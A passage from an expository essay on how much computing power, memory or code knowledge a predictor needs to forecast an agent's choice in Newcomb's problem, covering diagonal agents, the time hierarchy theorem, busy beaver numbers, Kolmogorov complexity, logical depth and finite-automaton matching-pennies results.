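3. If the forecast is "one box", D takes both boxes. If it is "both boxes", D takes only the opaque one.

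P always answers, so D always gets past the second step and then does the opposite of what P forecast, which makes P wrong about D. D is called a diagonal agent, and it needs T times the number of steps it takes to simulate one step of P, plus a few more. If P makes random choices that D can't see, D can work out which forecast is more likely and do the opposite, so P is right about D at most half the time. However, D may need far more steps to go through all the possible random choices.

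But a predictor with a large enough computing budget can predict D by running it to the end. Scriven himself notes that an agent with n options can falsify at most n − 1 predictors. With two options, if one predictor forecasts "one box" and another "both boxes", one of them will be right.

An agent could also read the code of whichever predictor it faces, run it, and do the opposite of what it predicts. This would defeat many predictors, but an agent that must answer within a fixed number of steps can't defeat them all. A predictor with enough steps to simulate the agent's entire run will predict its choice correctly.

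### The time hierarchy theorem

The same construction proves that a computer can solve strictly more problems when given more time. This result is the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965. The physicist Lloyd (2013) applies it to decision-making in *A Turing test for free will*.

Lloyd considers all programs that answer questions with yes or no. Each has a limit of T steps, where T can grow with the length of the program and the question, and failing to answer in time counts as no. Their answers form a table with a numbered row for each program and a numbered column for each question. Suppose some general method could find any entry of the table within T steps. Then a program g could take a number k, find program k's answer to question k, and give the opposite answer, also within T steps. So g would have its own row in the table. But in the column with g's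 own number, its answer would have to be the opposite of itself. So no method can find every entry within T steps.

Hartmanis and Stearns showed that about T² steps are enough to compute g, so a machine with that many steps can solve a problem that no machine can solve in T steps. Later proofs lowered the T² to a little more than T × log T.

The proof establishes Lloyd's conclusion that any general method for predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decision itself. Lloyd also says that a predictor needs at least as much effort as the agent on average, but this doesn't follow, because the proof constructs one contrary program for each method of prediction and doesn't show how common such programs are. A program that counts to a trillion and then one-boxes takes far longer to run than to predict.

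Nobody knows whether most programs lack such shortcuts. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) conjecture that any universal machine, meaning one that can reproduce the output of every program, must reproduce most of them by some form of step-by-step simulation. They try several ways of making the conjecture precise but don't settle it. They add that the programs needing simulation may differ from one universal machine to another. If so, one predictor might need much more computation than another to predict the same agent.

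### Predictors inside and outside the agent's world

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that a prediction can fail because the predictor is part of the same world as the agent. In a deterministic universe, the initial state fixes both the predictor's forecast P and the agent's action A. An observer outside the universe can always make a correct separate forecast, P\*, by setting it equal to A, even if P and A differ. But a predictor inside the universe has only P, which is a physical event such as putting money in a box. P is correct only if it equals A, and nothing guarantees that it does, since the initial state has already fixed both.

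The risk is greatest if the agent's action depends on the forecast. If A = f(P), a correct forecast has to satisfy P = f(P). In Newcomb's problem there are four possible ways to respond:

| How the agent responds | If the forecast is "one box" | If the forecast is "both boxes" | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | one box | one box | "one box" |
| Always two-boxes | both boxes | both boxes | "both boxes" |
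| Conforms to the forecast | one box | both boxes | either |
| Does the opposite | both boxes | one box | none |

Better information doesn't help a predictor facing an agent that does the opposite of what was predicted. Suppose the predictor forecasts "both boxes" whenever it can't find a solution. The agent will then one-box. An outside observer can foresee this, and so can the predictor, but if the predictor changed its forecast to "one box", the agent would two-box. In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) adds that an inside predictor can still hold the correct answer in its memory, as long as it doesn't reveal that answer. He also doubts that an outside predictor is a well-defined idea, because it's unclear what powers such an observer would have.

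Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* gives a simpler example, a device that receives a forecast of which light it will turn on, red or green, and then turns on the other one. Dorst accepts that the paradox arises only if the forecast is a physical event, but objects that this doesn't explain why a perfect predictor and such a device can't coexist. That objection may be right, but when the predictor is a program, the proof about the diagonal agent already shows why they can't.

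Rummens and Cuypers think that computing speed has nothing to do with the paradox. They grant that if both sides calculate at finite speed right up to the moment of action, the outcome depends on which is faster. So they require the predictor to commit at a definite earlier time, leaving the agent time to react, and claim that even an arbitrarily powerful predictor then fails. This is right if the agent sees the forecast. If the agent has to compute it, a sufficiently powerful predictor can do a calculation that the agent has no time to repeat, and Lewis and Richardson's reply still holds. Rummens and Cuypers treat seeing the forecast and computing it as much the same, but the difference is crucial when the predictor has limited computing power, because computing the forecast requires the agent to have more computing power than the predictor used, while seeing it requires almost none.

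### Would an agent in Newcomb's problem want to falsify the prediction?

Scriven grants that his theorem doesn't apply to someone with no motive to do the opposite of what was predicted, and the usual Newcomb payoffs don't provide that motive. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whichever forecast the agent computes, and it falsifies only a forecast of one-boxing.

An agent that computes the prediction and cares only about money takes both boxes whatever the result, because the second box adds $1,000 either way. A predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent can end up with just $1,000. An agent that would defy either prediction has to take only the opaque box when it's empty, which gives up $1,000, so it must value proving the predictor wrong at more than that. An agent that always one-boxes has no reason to defy the prediction either, since it gets the million only if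 the predictor is right about it.

The diagonal agent's winnings depend on what the predictor does when it can't finish its prediction. If the predictor fills the box, the agent gets $1,001,000. If it leaves the box empty, as Nozick's predictor does for agents that randomise, the agent gets nothing.

If both boxes are transparent, the agent can see whether the million is there, so it knows the forecast before it chooses. It can falsify the forecast without any calculation by taking both boxes if it sees the million and only the empty box if it doesn't. This agent defeats every predictor that follows the usual rule, however much computing power the predictor has. Lewis and Richardson denied that a single agent could do this if it had to compute the forecast. But an agent that wants money has no reason to use this strategy, because it gives up $1,000 whenever the box is empty.

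The predictor can avoid the contradiction by forecasting only what the agent would do on seeing the million, and filling the box if and only if the agent would then one-box. If the agent is a program, this question has a definite answer, and a predictor with enough steps can find it by showing a copy of the agent a full box. The contrary agent would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the million out. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing, but this doesn't falsify the forecast, which was about what it would do if the box were full.

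## What does the length of the agent's source code tell a predictor?

A predictor that has the agent's complete source code can run a copy of the agent if it has enough steps. The length of the code is quick to measure, but length alone is a very poor guide to how many steps the predictor should set aside.

An agent whose first line outputs "one box" and stops will answer at once even if a million more lines follow, because the program never reaches them. Ordinary large programs are a little like this, because they contain instructions for thousands of situations and use only a few at a time. A short program, however, can run for an enormous time before it answers.

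### How long can a short program run?

In 1962 Tibor Radó introduced a function that measures this, the busy beaver function BB(n). He defined it using Turing machines, a simple model of a computer. A Turing machine moves along an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, with every cell starting at 0. It has n states, and for each state and symbol it has one instruction, which is either to halt or to write a symbol, move one cell left or right, and enter a given state. Some n-state machines run forever. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that halts.

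Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* gives the number of n-state machines as (4n + 1)^(2n). The base-2 logarithm of that number, rounded up, is the number of bits needed to specify one machine, so it serves as the length of the source code.

| States | Bits needed to specify a machine | Longest run of any machine that halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 | 23 | 21 |
| 4 | 33 | 107 |
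| 5 | 44 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 56 | unknown |

An agent can base its choice on such a machine. For example, it could run the machine until it halts, then take one box if the tape holds an odd number of 1s and both boxes if the number is even. The five-state record holder halts after 47 million steps with an even number of 1s (4,098), so an agent running it would take both boxes.

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found that machine in 1989. In effect, it starts with x = 0 and repeatedly replaces x with (5x + 18)/3 if x is divisible by 3, or with (5x + 22)/3 if dividing x by 3 leaves a remainder of 1. It halts if the remainder is 2. This gives 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on up to 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2. The machine spends most of its 47 million steps moving back and forth along the tape to do the arithmetic. A predictor that understood the machine could find where it halts with fifteen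 small calculations, but the rule's length doesn't show that it will take fifteen rather than five or a billion.

Allen Brady published the proof of the four-state value in 1983. In 2024, an online collaboration released a proof of the five-state value that the proof-checking program Coq had verified. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the proof works. Leaving out redundant machines cuts the nearly 17 trillion candidates to 181,385,789. Simulation identifies those that halt. For most of the others, a program shows that the machine never halts by finding a set of tape configurations that includes every one the machine will reach, contains no halting configuration, and can't be left by taking another step. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs because no general method worked on them. One of these settles into a repeating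 loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so no simulator could have discovered the loop by running it.

Nobody knows the six-state value. In June 2025, a contributor called mxdys found the current record holder, a machine whose source code fits in seven bytes. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page, it halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10). Read from the right, the bound starts with a tower of about eight tens. The value of that tower is the number of tens in a second tower, and the value of the second is the number of tens in a third. Even the much smaller record from 2022 had too many digits to write one on every atom in the universe, as Quanta Magazine (2025) reported.

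### Can a predictor choose a safe time budget from the length?

A cautious predictor might run an agent of length n for a very large number of steps, f(n), and assume that an agent that hasn't answered by then never will. For five-state machines, 47,176,870 steps would be enough. Is there a formula for f(n) that works for every length?

No computable step budget is large enough for every program length, whether it is 2^n or a tower of n tens. Aaronson gives a short proof. Suppose some program could compute a function f(n) that is at least BB(n) for every n. One could then find out whether any n-state machine ever halts by running it for f(n) steps. BB(n) is the most steps that any n-state machine takes before halting, so a machine still running after f(n) steps will never halt. This would solve the halting problem, the task of deciding for any given program whether it ever stops, and Turing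 proved in the 1930s that no program can do that. Aaronson also shows that BB(n) eventually overtakes any computable function and stays above it.

That proof concerns predictors that simulate. The diagonal agent extends the conclusion to predictors that use other methods. It defeats any predictor that always answers within f(n) steps, where f is computable, and it always answers. So even if every agent is guaranteed to answer eventually, no predictor whose step limit is a computable function of the agent's length is right about all of them. A simulator with no step limit would be right about all of them, but it might not finish before it has to fill the box.

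Searching for proofs doesn't solve this problem either. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine, which by Aaronson's formula takes 333 bits, that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture, unproved since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A 748-state machine, at about 17,000 bits, searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove this within ZF. The bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research bulletin, reports a 493-state machine that does the same for a stronger set of axioms. So for some agents of a couple of kilobytes, a predictor that relies on ZF can never prove whether they will answer at all.

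*Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* argues that short programs which stop only after a very long time are exceptions, and that the longer a program has been running, the less likely it is to stop. If agents' code were random, a predictor could therefore assume that any program still running after a set time will never stop, and it would seldom be wrong. But agents' code is not random, and an agent designed to deliberate for a week is likely to be one of the exceptions.

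### What could a predictor do with extra information?

BB(n) is a definite number even though no program can compute it for every n. Each agent's outcome is also definite, since the agent takes one box, takes both or never answers. A predictor that already had a table of these outcomes could therefore be right about every program of up to n bits. There are 2^k programs of exactly k bits, so the table needs 2^(n+1) − 1 entries. That is about two million entries for programs of up to 20 bits and more than 10^30 for programs of up to 100 bits.

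*Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020) describes a far more compact substitute, the number of programs up to n bits that halt. If n is 2, there are seven programs. Suppose the predictor knows that exactly four of them halt. It runs all seven, giving each one step in turn, and records any answers. When the fourth program halts, the predictor knows that the other three never will. The count can't exceed 2^(n+1) − 1, so it fits in n + 1 bits. *From Philosophy to Program Size* concludes more generally that the answers to N questions about halting contain only about log N bits of information, because they are never independent.

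The drawback is that the predictor has to wait until the slowest halting program stops, and there is no computable limit on how long that takes. For six-state machines, the number that halt fits in 56 bits and would in principle be enough to determine whether each one halts, but a predictor using it would have to wait for longer than the record run above. Aaronson suggests giving the predictor the n-state busy beaver itself instead. The predictor starts it at the same moment as the agent, and if the busy beaver stops first, the agent will never answer. This also takes BB(n) steps. A full table avoids the wait, but it is exponentially longer than the count or the busy beaver's code.

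Could the advice be much shorter than n bits? The answer depends on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { length of p : program p outputs x }

The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, because a program of fixed length can translate from one language to another. Suppose m bits of advice are enough to determine which programs up to n bits halt. One can then run the programs that halt, list their outputs, and find the first string that isn't on the list. By definition this string has complexity greater than n, but the m bits and some fixed instructions were enough to produce it. So m must be at least n, apart from a small overhead. The first n binary digits of Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, come close to this minimum.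 They settle the halting problem for programs up to n bits, and *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems* (2009) shows that they can't settle it for programs more than a constant number of bits longer.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an agent's code discounts repetition, but it isn't a much better guide to running time than the code's length. An agent that one-boxes at once but carries a million random bits it never reads has high complexity, while the six-state record holder has very low complexity and runs far longer. The predictor also couldn't rely on measuring Kolmogorov complexity. If a program could compute it for every string, a slightly longer program could use it to find and print a string too complex for any program of that length to print.

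### What if the agent has a deadline?

The difficulties so far arise because the agent has no time limit. Suppose instead that it must answer within T steps, and that missing the deadline counts as taking both boxes. If the predictor needs two steps to simulate each of the agent's steps, as before, then a little over 2T steps are enough to predict every such agent correctly.

But T can be enormous compared with the length of the agent's description, which consists of its code and its deadline. A deadline of a billion steps takes only 30 bits to write in binary, and each further bit doubles the largest possible deadline. Simulation time can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the description. Could a cleverer predictor study the code and answer in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of that length, such as its cube?

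It can't, if it has to be right about every agent. Computer scientists use the name EXPTIME for the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve within 2^p(n) steps on inputs of n bits, where p is a polynomial. Predicting agents with deadlines belongs to this class, because simulation is fast enough. It is also at least as hard as anything else in the class, as the following construction shows:

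1. Take any problem in EXPTIME, a program M that solves it within 2^p(n) steps, and an input x.
2. Write an agent that runs M on x, takes one box if the answer is yes, and takes both if the answer is no.
3. Give the agent a deadline somewhat above 2^p(n). In binary this number has only a few more than p(n) digits, so the whole description is short and quick to write.
4. Ask the predictor what the agent will do.

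The forecast is the answer to the original problem. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be reduced to it. If a polynomial-time predictor were right about every agent with a deadline, it could be used to solve every problem in EXPTIME in polynomial time, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

Working out which side can force a win from a given chess position is also complete for EXPTIME when the board can be any size. With a long enough deadline, such an agent could take one box if and only if White can force a win from a particular position on a 100-by-100 board. A predictor would then have to solve the position or already know the answer.

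The agent in this construction uses exponential time, and the simulator needs only slightly more than the agent's deadline, so the result doesn't show that prediction takes exponentially longer than deliberation. The deadline is exponentially larger than the number of bits needed to write it down. Writing the deadline as a row of T strokes would make the description so long that simulation would count as polynomial, without changing the agent or the work of predicting it. The deadline is therefore a much better guide than length to how much computing time is enough. The result also applies only to predictors that are never wrong. It doesn't limit average accuracy, and a fast predictor may do very well if few agents play giant chess.

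### Can a predictor learn the agent's general policy?

A predictor might want to know more than what the agent will do on one occasion, such as whether it would one-box whatever the prizes. No algorithm can answer such questions for every program, by Rice's theorem, which Bédard (2025) treats alongside the halting problem in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. The theorem applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes, rather than on how its text looks, and that some programs have and others lack.

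This holds for one-boxing because we can turn any machine M into an agent that runs M, ignores the result and then takes one box. The agent one-boxes if and only if M halts, so a general method for deciding whether an agent one-boxes would solve the halting problem.

A deadline removes this difficulty for a single choice but not for a policy. Suppose that when the large prize is k dollars, an agent runs M for k steps, then takes both boxes if M has halted and one box otherwise. The agent answers promptly for every prize, and a simulator can predict its choice for any given prize. But the agent one-boxes for all prizes only if M never halts, and no general method can establish that. In Newcomb's problem itself the prizes are fixed, so a predictor needs to predict only the choice for those prizes.

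Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but not methods that work for nearly all. The five-state proof is encouraging because a single technique settled more than 99.87 per cent of the machines that didn't simply loop. However, these machines were very small, and the question was only whether they halt.

### A better measure than length

Logical depth is the most promising alternative to length as a guide to how hard an agent is to predict. The physicist Charles Bennett, who devised it, describes it in *Complexity in the Universe* (1994) as the plausible number of computing steps in an object's history. A fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution. Even an old rock may be shallow if a computer could quickly reproduce its uneventful history.

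A simple definition of a string's depth would be the running time of the shortest program that outputs it. This is fragile, because a program only a few bits longer might be far faster. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) describes Bennett's successive attempts to fix this. One defines the depth of a string at level s as the running time of the fastest program that outputs it and is at most s bits longer than the shortest. A string of zeros is shallow, because a tiny loop prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program is little more than an instruction to print its bits. The second million digits of pi may be deep, since the only short program known for them is slow, but nobody has proved that no faster one exists.

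If a predictor has to forecast what an agent would do in a million variants of the problem, the relevant quantity is the depth of the list of choices relative to the agent's source code. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) describes this kind of relative depth as the time that the shortest program takes to produce one string from another. A single choice of boxes is only one bit, so it is never deep. An agent that always counts to a trillion and then one-boxes has a shallow list, however long it runs. Adding unused lines of code doesn't change the list. An agent whose choices depend on settling hard chess positions might have a deep list.

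With Bennett's slack included, relative depth also limits how short a fast program can be. If the list has depth t at level s, any program that produces it from the source code in fewer than t steps must be more than s bits longer than the shortest program that produces it from the source code at any speed. A predictor can therefore finish in fewer than t steps only by storing extra information, as with the answer table.

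Depth has serious drawbacks as a practical measure. A predictor has no general way to compute it, and a small change in the slack can change it enormously. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, use a closely related definition of a string's depth, the shortest running time of any program for the string that can be compressed by at most b bits. They construct a sequence of strings whose depth grows faster than any computable function, but stays below some computable function if b is raised by one.

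Doty and Moser (2007), in *Feasible Depth*, developed versions of depth for observers with limited resources, including one for polynomial-time observers. They proved that an exponential-time counterpart of the halting problem is deep in the polynomial-time sense, and that trivial and random sequences are shallow. This suggests that the full list of answers for agents with deadlines is also deep, even though many agents on it are easy to predict.

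## How much larger must a predictor be if it sees only behaviour?

A predictor that can't read an agent's source code may still be able to watch the agent make the same kind of choice repeatedly, and forecast each choice before it happens. For a simple kind of machine, game theorists have worked out how much more memory than the agent the predictor needs before its forecasts become reliable.

### Finite automata and matching pennies

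The machine here is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states. *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* (Neyman 1997) defines an automaton by its set of states, its starting state, the move it makes in each state, and a rule that picks its next state from its current state and the other player's last move. An automaton that copies the other player's last move needs two states, one for each move it might copy. One that plays 0, 0, 1 over and over needs three. An automaton's only memory is its current state, so a machine with m states has log₂ m bits of memory.

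The standard test is a repeated game of matching pennies. In each round the agent and the predictor simultaneously pick 0 or 1, and the predictor takes a point from the agent if the picks match but loses one to the agent if they differ. *The IMP game* (2016) traces this set-up to Scriven's contest between a predictor and a contrary person. The agent therefore wants to be unpredictable, which an agent in Newcomb's problem usually doesn't. In a single round, each side does best by choosing at random, and the predictor is right half the time.

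In the repeated game, the agent picks an automaton with k states and the predictor picks one with m. Either side may choose its automaton at random, and neither sees the other's choice, but both machines are deterministic once play starts. Because they have only k × m combinations of states, play eventually repeats in a cycle, so the predictor's long-run accuracy is well defined. The ban on randomising during play is essential, because an automaton that could toss a fair coin in every round would need only one state to hold any predictor to 50 per cent. Neyman calls the theory of that case trivial.

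### When extra memory achieves nothing

Ben-Porath (1993) proved in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* that a predictor with many more states than the agent may do no better than in a single round. If the agent has k states and the predictor has m, this holds in the limit as both grow, provided that (log m)/k tends to zero, which means that m grows less than exponentially in k. For example, m could be any fixed power of k, such as k³ or k¹⁰.

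The proof gives the agent a simple strategy. It tosses a fair coin k times before play begins, then repeats the resulting k moves in a loop, whatever the predictor does. This takes k states. Now consider the predictor at the start of the loop. Its current state determines how it will guess, and the coin tosses were independent of that, so it has an even chance of being right about each of the next k moves. By a standard bound, the chance that a particular state leads it to get more than a fraction 1/2 + ε of them right is at most exp(−2ε²k). The predictor has m states to start from, so the chance that any of them does that well is at most

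m × exp(−2ε²k).

If m grows less than exponentially, this goes to zero for every ε above zero. For an agent with 1,000 states and a predictor with a billion, the chance that the predictor can get more than 65 per cent of the loop right is below one in ten billion. A billion states hold only about 30 bits of memory, far fewer than the 1,000 random bits in the loop.

If the predictor is much smaller than the agent, the agent doesn't need to draw its loop at random. Neyman shows that when m log m is negligible compared with k, a single fixed loop limits every m-state predictor to about 50% accuracy. The agent could publish this loop without helping such a predictor, which has too few states to store it.

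Neyman also describes a 1988 result of Lehrer's about players who act on only the latest few rounds, as Aaronson's key-press program did. If the agent remembers n rounds, the predictor gains nothing in the limit unless its own memory grows exponentially in n. This is because a short memory can produce a long loop. Ten remembered moves, with two options each, can form 1,024 different sequences, and an agent can order its moves so that it passes through all of them before repeating any. A predictor that remembers only a few hundred rounds may never see the loop repeat.

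### The exponential threshold

So the predictor needs exponentially many states, but this does not show that every exponential rate is enough. Ben-Porath's method tries every possible automaton in turn, playing the best reply to each until that automaton mispredicts the agent's move. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) reports that in matching pennies this takes k^(2k+2) × 2^k states against an agent with k states, which is more than 10^100 for a 30-state agent.

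Neyman found a much cheaper method, which doesn't try to identify the agent's automaton. The predictor's automaton contains a long list of guesses and works through them as follows:

1. Each guess is a random sequence of k forecasts, together with a random point in the sequence to jump back to.
2. The predictor makes the k forecasts in order. As soon as one is wrong, it abandons the guess and starts on the next.
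3. If all k are right, it jumps back to the chosen point and repeats the sequence from there for as long as it stays right.

Over k correct forecasts, the agent passes through k + 1 states, counting the one it ends in, but it has only k, so it must have been in one of them twice. If the predictor jumps back to the state it was in when the agent was last in its present state, the two machines return to an earlier combination of states. The play since then will repeat forever, with every forecast correct. A random sequence of forecasts is right with probability 1 in 2^k, and the jump is right with probability at least 1 in k, so some multiple of k × 2^k guesses will almost certainly include a success. Each guess takes k states.

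The total is a multiple of k² × 2^k. The factor of k² hardly matters, because the logarithm of the total divided by k tends to log 2 as k grows. In general, Neyman's method succeeds if m grows faster than a^k, where a is the number of moves available to the agent.

Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found the exact threshold. In his talk abstract Neyman, in *Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, explains "effective prediction" as being able, with high probability, to play a best reply in most rounds whatever the payoffs are. If the agent has |I| possible moves and the predictor |J|, the predictor can do this in the limit if and only if

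lim inf (log m)/k ≥ min(log |I|, log |J|).

Roughly, log m must be at least k times the logarithm of the number of actions available to the agent or to the predictor, whichever is smaller. The smaller number matters because the predictor only needs to know which of its own moves to make. A Newcomb predictor can only fill the box or leave it empty, so the number to use is two, even if the agent has a hundred options.

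With two actions, the threshold is about 2^k states, which is 1,073,741,824 for k = 30 and about 1.3 × 10^30 for k = 100. The theorem describes only what happens as k grows without limit, so it guarantees nothing about an agent with exactly 30 states. Makarov's counting argument applies to particular sizes, but it concerns a single predictor that must eventually stop making errors against every k-state agent. Such a predictor needs a separate cycle of at least k states for each loop of k moves that isn't a shorter loop repeated, with loops that differ only in where they start counted as one. For k = 30, these cycles contain at least 1,073,708,010 states in total. Makarov also proves that 2^k times some power of k is enough.

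These numbers are smaller when expressed as bits of memory. A machine with 30 bits has about a billion states, and one with 100 bits has about 10^30. The predictor needs about as many bits as the agent has states. But the number of states doesn't include the length of the predictor's instructions. Makarov's proof shows that some random arrangement of guesses must work, but it doesn't construct one, so it leaves open whether a short program could generate such a list.

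### Below the threshold

Prediction doesn't suddenly fail below 2^k. Neyman and Spencer report that if m grows like 1.999^k, the predictor is still almost always right. Their argument for the other half of the theorem uses information theory, and in matching pennies it limits the predictor's accuracy R in the limit by

1 − H(R) ≤ (log₂ m)/k, where H(R) = −R log₂ R − (1 − R) log₂ (1 − R).

H(R) measures the uncertainty that remains about a move after a forecast of accuracy R. It is 1 bit for R = 0.5 and zero for R = 1. The predictor in effect stores a compressed summary of the agent's k random moves, and a shorter summary must contain more errors. With k/10 bits of memory its accuracy can't exceed 68 per cent, with k/2 bits 89 per cent, and with 9k/10 bits 98.7 per cent. With 1.999^k memory states, it must still be wrong in at least about one round in 22,000. Neyman and Spencer leave open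 how close a predictor can get to these limits.

Besides memory, the predictor needs many rounds of play. Neyman's guarantee for the guessing method applies to play that lasts some multiple of k³ × 2^k rounds. For k = 30, k³ × 2^k is about 29 trillion, and that many rounds would take more than 900,000 years at one round a second. The typical wait would be much shorter, because the predictor can usually rule out a wrong guess within a round or two, but it would still be billions of rounds.

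A predictor with far more memory can learn much faster. Hibbard (2011), in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, describes one that simulates every automaton up to a given size, eliminates each one whose output turns out wrong, and forecasts the move of the first one left on its list. If it instead forecast the move that most of the remaining automata would make, each error would eliminate at least half of them. Makarov counts k^(2k+1) × 2^k automata with k states, so a predictor of 30-state agents would make at most 329 errors, however long it played. For k states, this limit is of the order of k log k. Neyman and Spencer cite a proof that a predictor with unlimited memory is right in nearly every round if the game lasts much longer than k log k rounds. Neyman conjectures that in a much shorter game its accuracy can't exceed 50 per cent by more than a vanishing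 amount.

### If the predictor knows the automaton

A predictor that knows the agent's automaton and its starting state needs only k states. It can run a copy of the automaton from the same starting state and forecast the move that the agent makes in its current state. The agent's next state depends on its current state and the predictor's forecast. The predictor knows both, so it can move its copy to the same next state, and every forecast is right from the first round on. The agent can't see the forecast and then do the opposite, because both sides move at once.

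Makarov's paper covers some cases between full knowledge and none. The table shows how many states are enough, or necessary, for a predictor that eventually stops making errors.

| What the predictor knows about the agent | States | For k = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole automaton and its starting state | k are enough | 30 |
| The whole automaton, but not its starting state | k² are enough | 900 |
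| The order in which it visits its states while the predictor is right, but not its moves or starting state | roughly 2^k are necessary for some agents | about a billion |
| Only its number of states | roughly 2^k are necessary | about a billion |

If the predictor knows the agent's k-state automaton but not its starting state, it can use k copies of the automaton, one for each possible starting state, and switch copies when it makes an error. This takes k² states in total. Makarov found that k states seem to be enough for agents with one to four states, and conjectures that k², or at least its order of growth, can be reduced in general. But knowing the order of the agent's states helps very little without knowing its moves. Most of the added size comes from not knowing the moves, which are k yes-or-no facts that can be set in 2^k ways.

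The exponential gap thus comes from not knowing the code. However, the comparison slightly favours the predictor with the code, because its k states suit one particular agent. A predictor that must handle any agent also has to store what it reads. Two agents with different loops of k moves must leave it in different states, or it would forecast the same moves for both. So it needs at least 2^k states too, unless it can keep the code outside its own memory and consult it while predicting. Without that outside storage, reading the code saves it only the errors and waiting involved in learning from behaviour.

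### Predictors measured by program length

An automaton has to fit everything it learns into a fixed number of states. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, by contrast considers predictors with unlimited time, memory and data, and asks how long their programs must be. The predictor sees the first n symbols of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and forecasts the next. It learns to predict the sequence if it makes only finitely many errors. Legg measures both predictors and sequences by Kolmogorov complexity.

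His theorem is that a predictor p able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n:

K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n. The proof applies the diagonal agent's method at every step, by adding a few instructions to p's program so that it outputs the opposite of each forecast. The result is a sequence that p always gets wrong, and whose complexity is at most a constant above p's own. But p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, so this one must be more complex than n, and p can be simpler than that by at most the constant. As with the diagonal agent, randomising doesn't help the predictor.

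Legg also shows that a predictor of only slightly more than n bits is enough. It uses the number of programs that go on writing forever to identify which ones do, much as the number of halting programs can be used to identify the ones that halt. The waiting time is just as long.

The theorem is about predictors that succeed on every sequence in a class, and a very short program can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros. Legg also proves that a single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth symbol within 2^n steps. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and uses the first whose output matches the sequence so far. Sequences that need a complex predictor are therefore extremely slow to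 compute. Hibbard points out that for n above 400, 2^n exceeds 10^120, Lloyd's estimate of the number of operations the universe can have performed in its history.

The predictor's program can be short for any sequence that a physical agent could generate. Legg's short predictor eventually learns any repeating cycle of moves, however long the cycle, which no finite automaton can do. But it needs memory that keeps growing and, after a few hundred symbols, more computing time than is available in the universe.

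### Hibbard's arms race

The sequences in Legg's theorem don't react to the forecasts. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008) turns the problem into a game of matching pennies between two programs, a predictor and an evader, each of which sees the other's earlier moves. Hibbard proves that, for any computable time limit f(n) on the nth move, some predictor eventually predicts every evader that keeps within the limit, and some evader eventually evades every predictor that keeps within it.

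The winning predictor simulates every evader program of up to n bits on the game so far, giving each f(n+1) steps. It discards the programs whose output doesn't match the evader's actual moves, then copies the next move of the first one left. The winning evader uses the same program with its output reversed. Hibbard concludes that the game is an arms race in computing resources, in which a side wins if it can simulate all its possible opponents. The exception is again a player with true randomness, which wins half the rounds against anyone.

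The predictor does seem to need some advantage in running time. The LessWrong post *logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class* gives a theorem that a predictor whose running time is of order f(n) can't in general do as well as every other predictor with that limit, even if "as well" only means assigning the true sequence a probability within a constant factor of the other's.

To test whether the arms race also occurs with modest resources, Hibbard ran software experiments with predictors and evaders that learn using lookup tables. The size of a player's table represented its computing resources. Both players normally started with tables of the same size, and a player's table grew when it won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the resources and kept them. The contest became stable only when Hibbard made the players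 choose at random more often.

The experiments are weak evidence about how much larger a predictor has to be. Hibbard's rules reward each win with a bigger table, so a small lead tends to grow even if a bigger table helps only slightly. The experiments show that table size matters to this kind of learner, but don't measure how accuracy depends on the ratio between the two tables.

### A single choice with no history

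All these results let the predictor make errors, possibly a great many, while it learns. In the usual Newcomb problem the agent chooses only once, and the predictor may never have seen it before. An empty record is equally consistent with automata that one-box in their starting state and automata that two-box in it, however much memory the predictor has. Without the agent's code, the predictor has to rely on other agents' choices, as in prediction from categories of people, or on what this agent did in other situations.

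Even a long record is enough to predict the next choice only if the predictor can assume some limit on the agent. An automaton that always one-boxes needs one state, while one with 1,001 states can one-box a thousand times and then always take both boxes. The two automata have identical records after a thousand rounds. Legg acknowledges that his notion of learning has the same gap, because a predictor can be guaranteed to stop making errors eventually without anyone knowing when.

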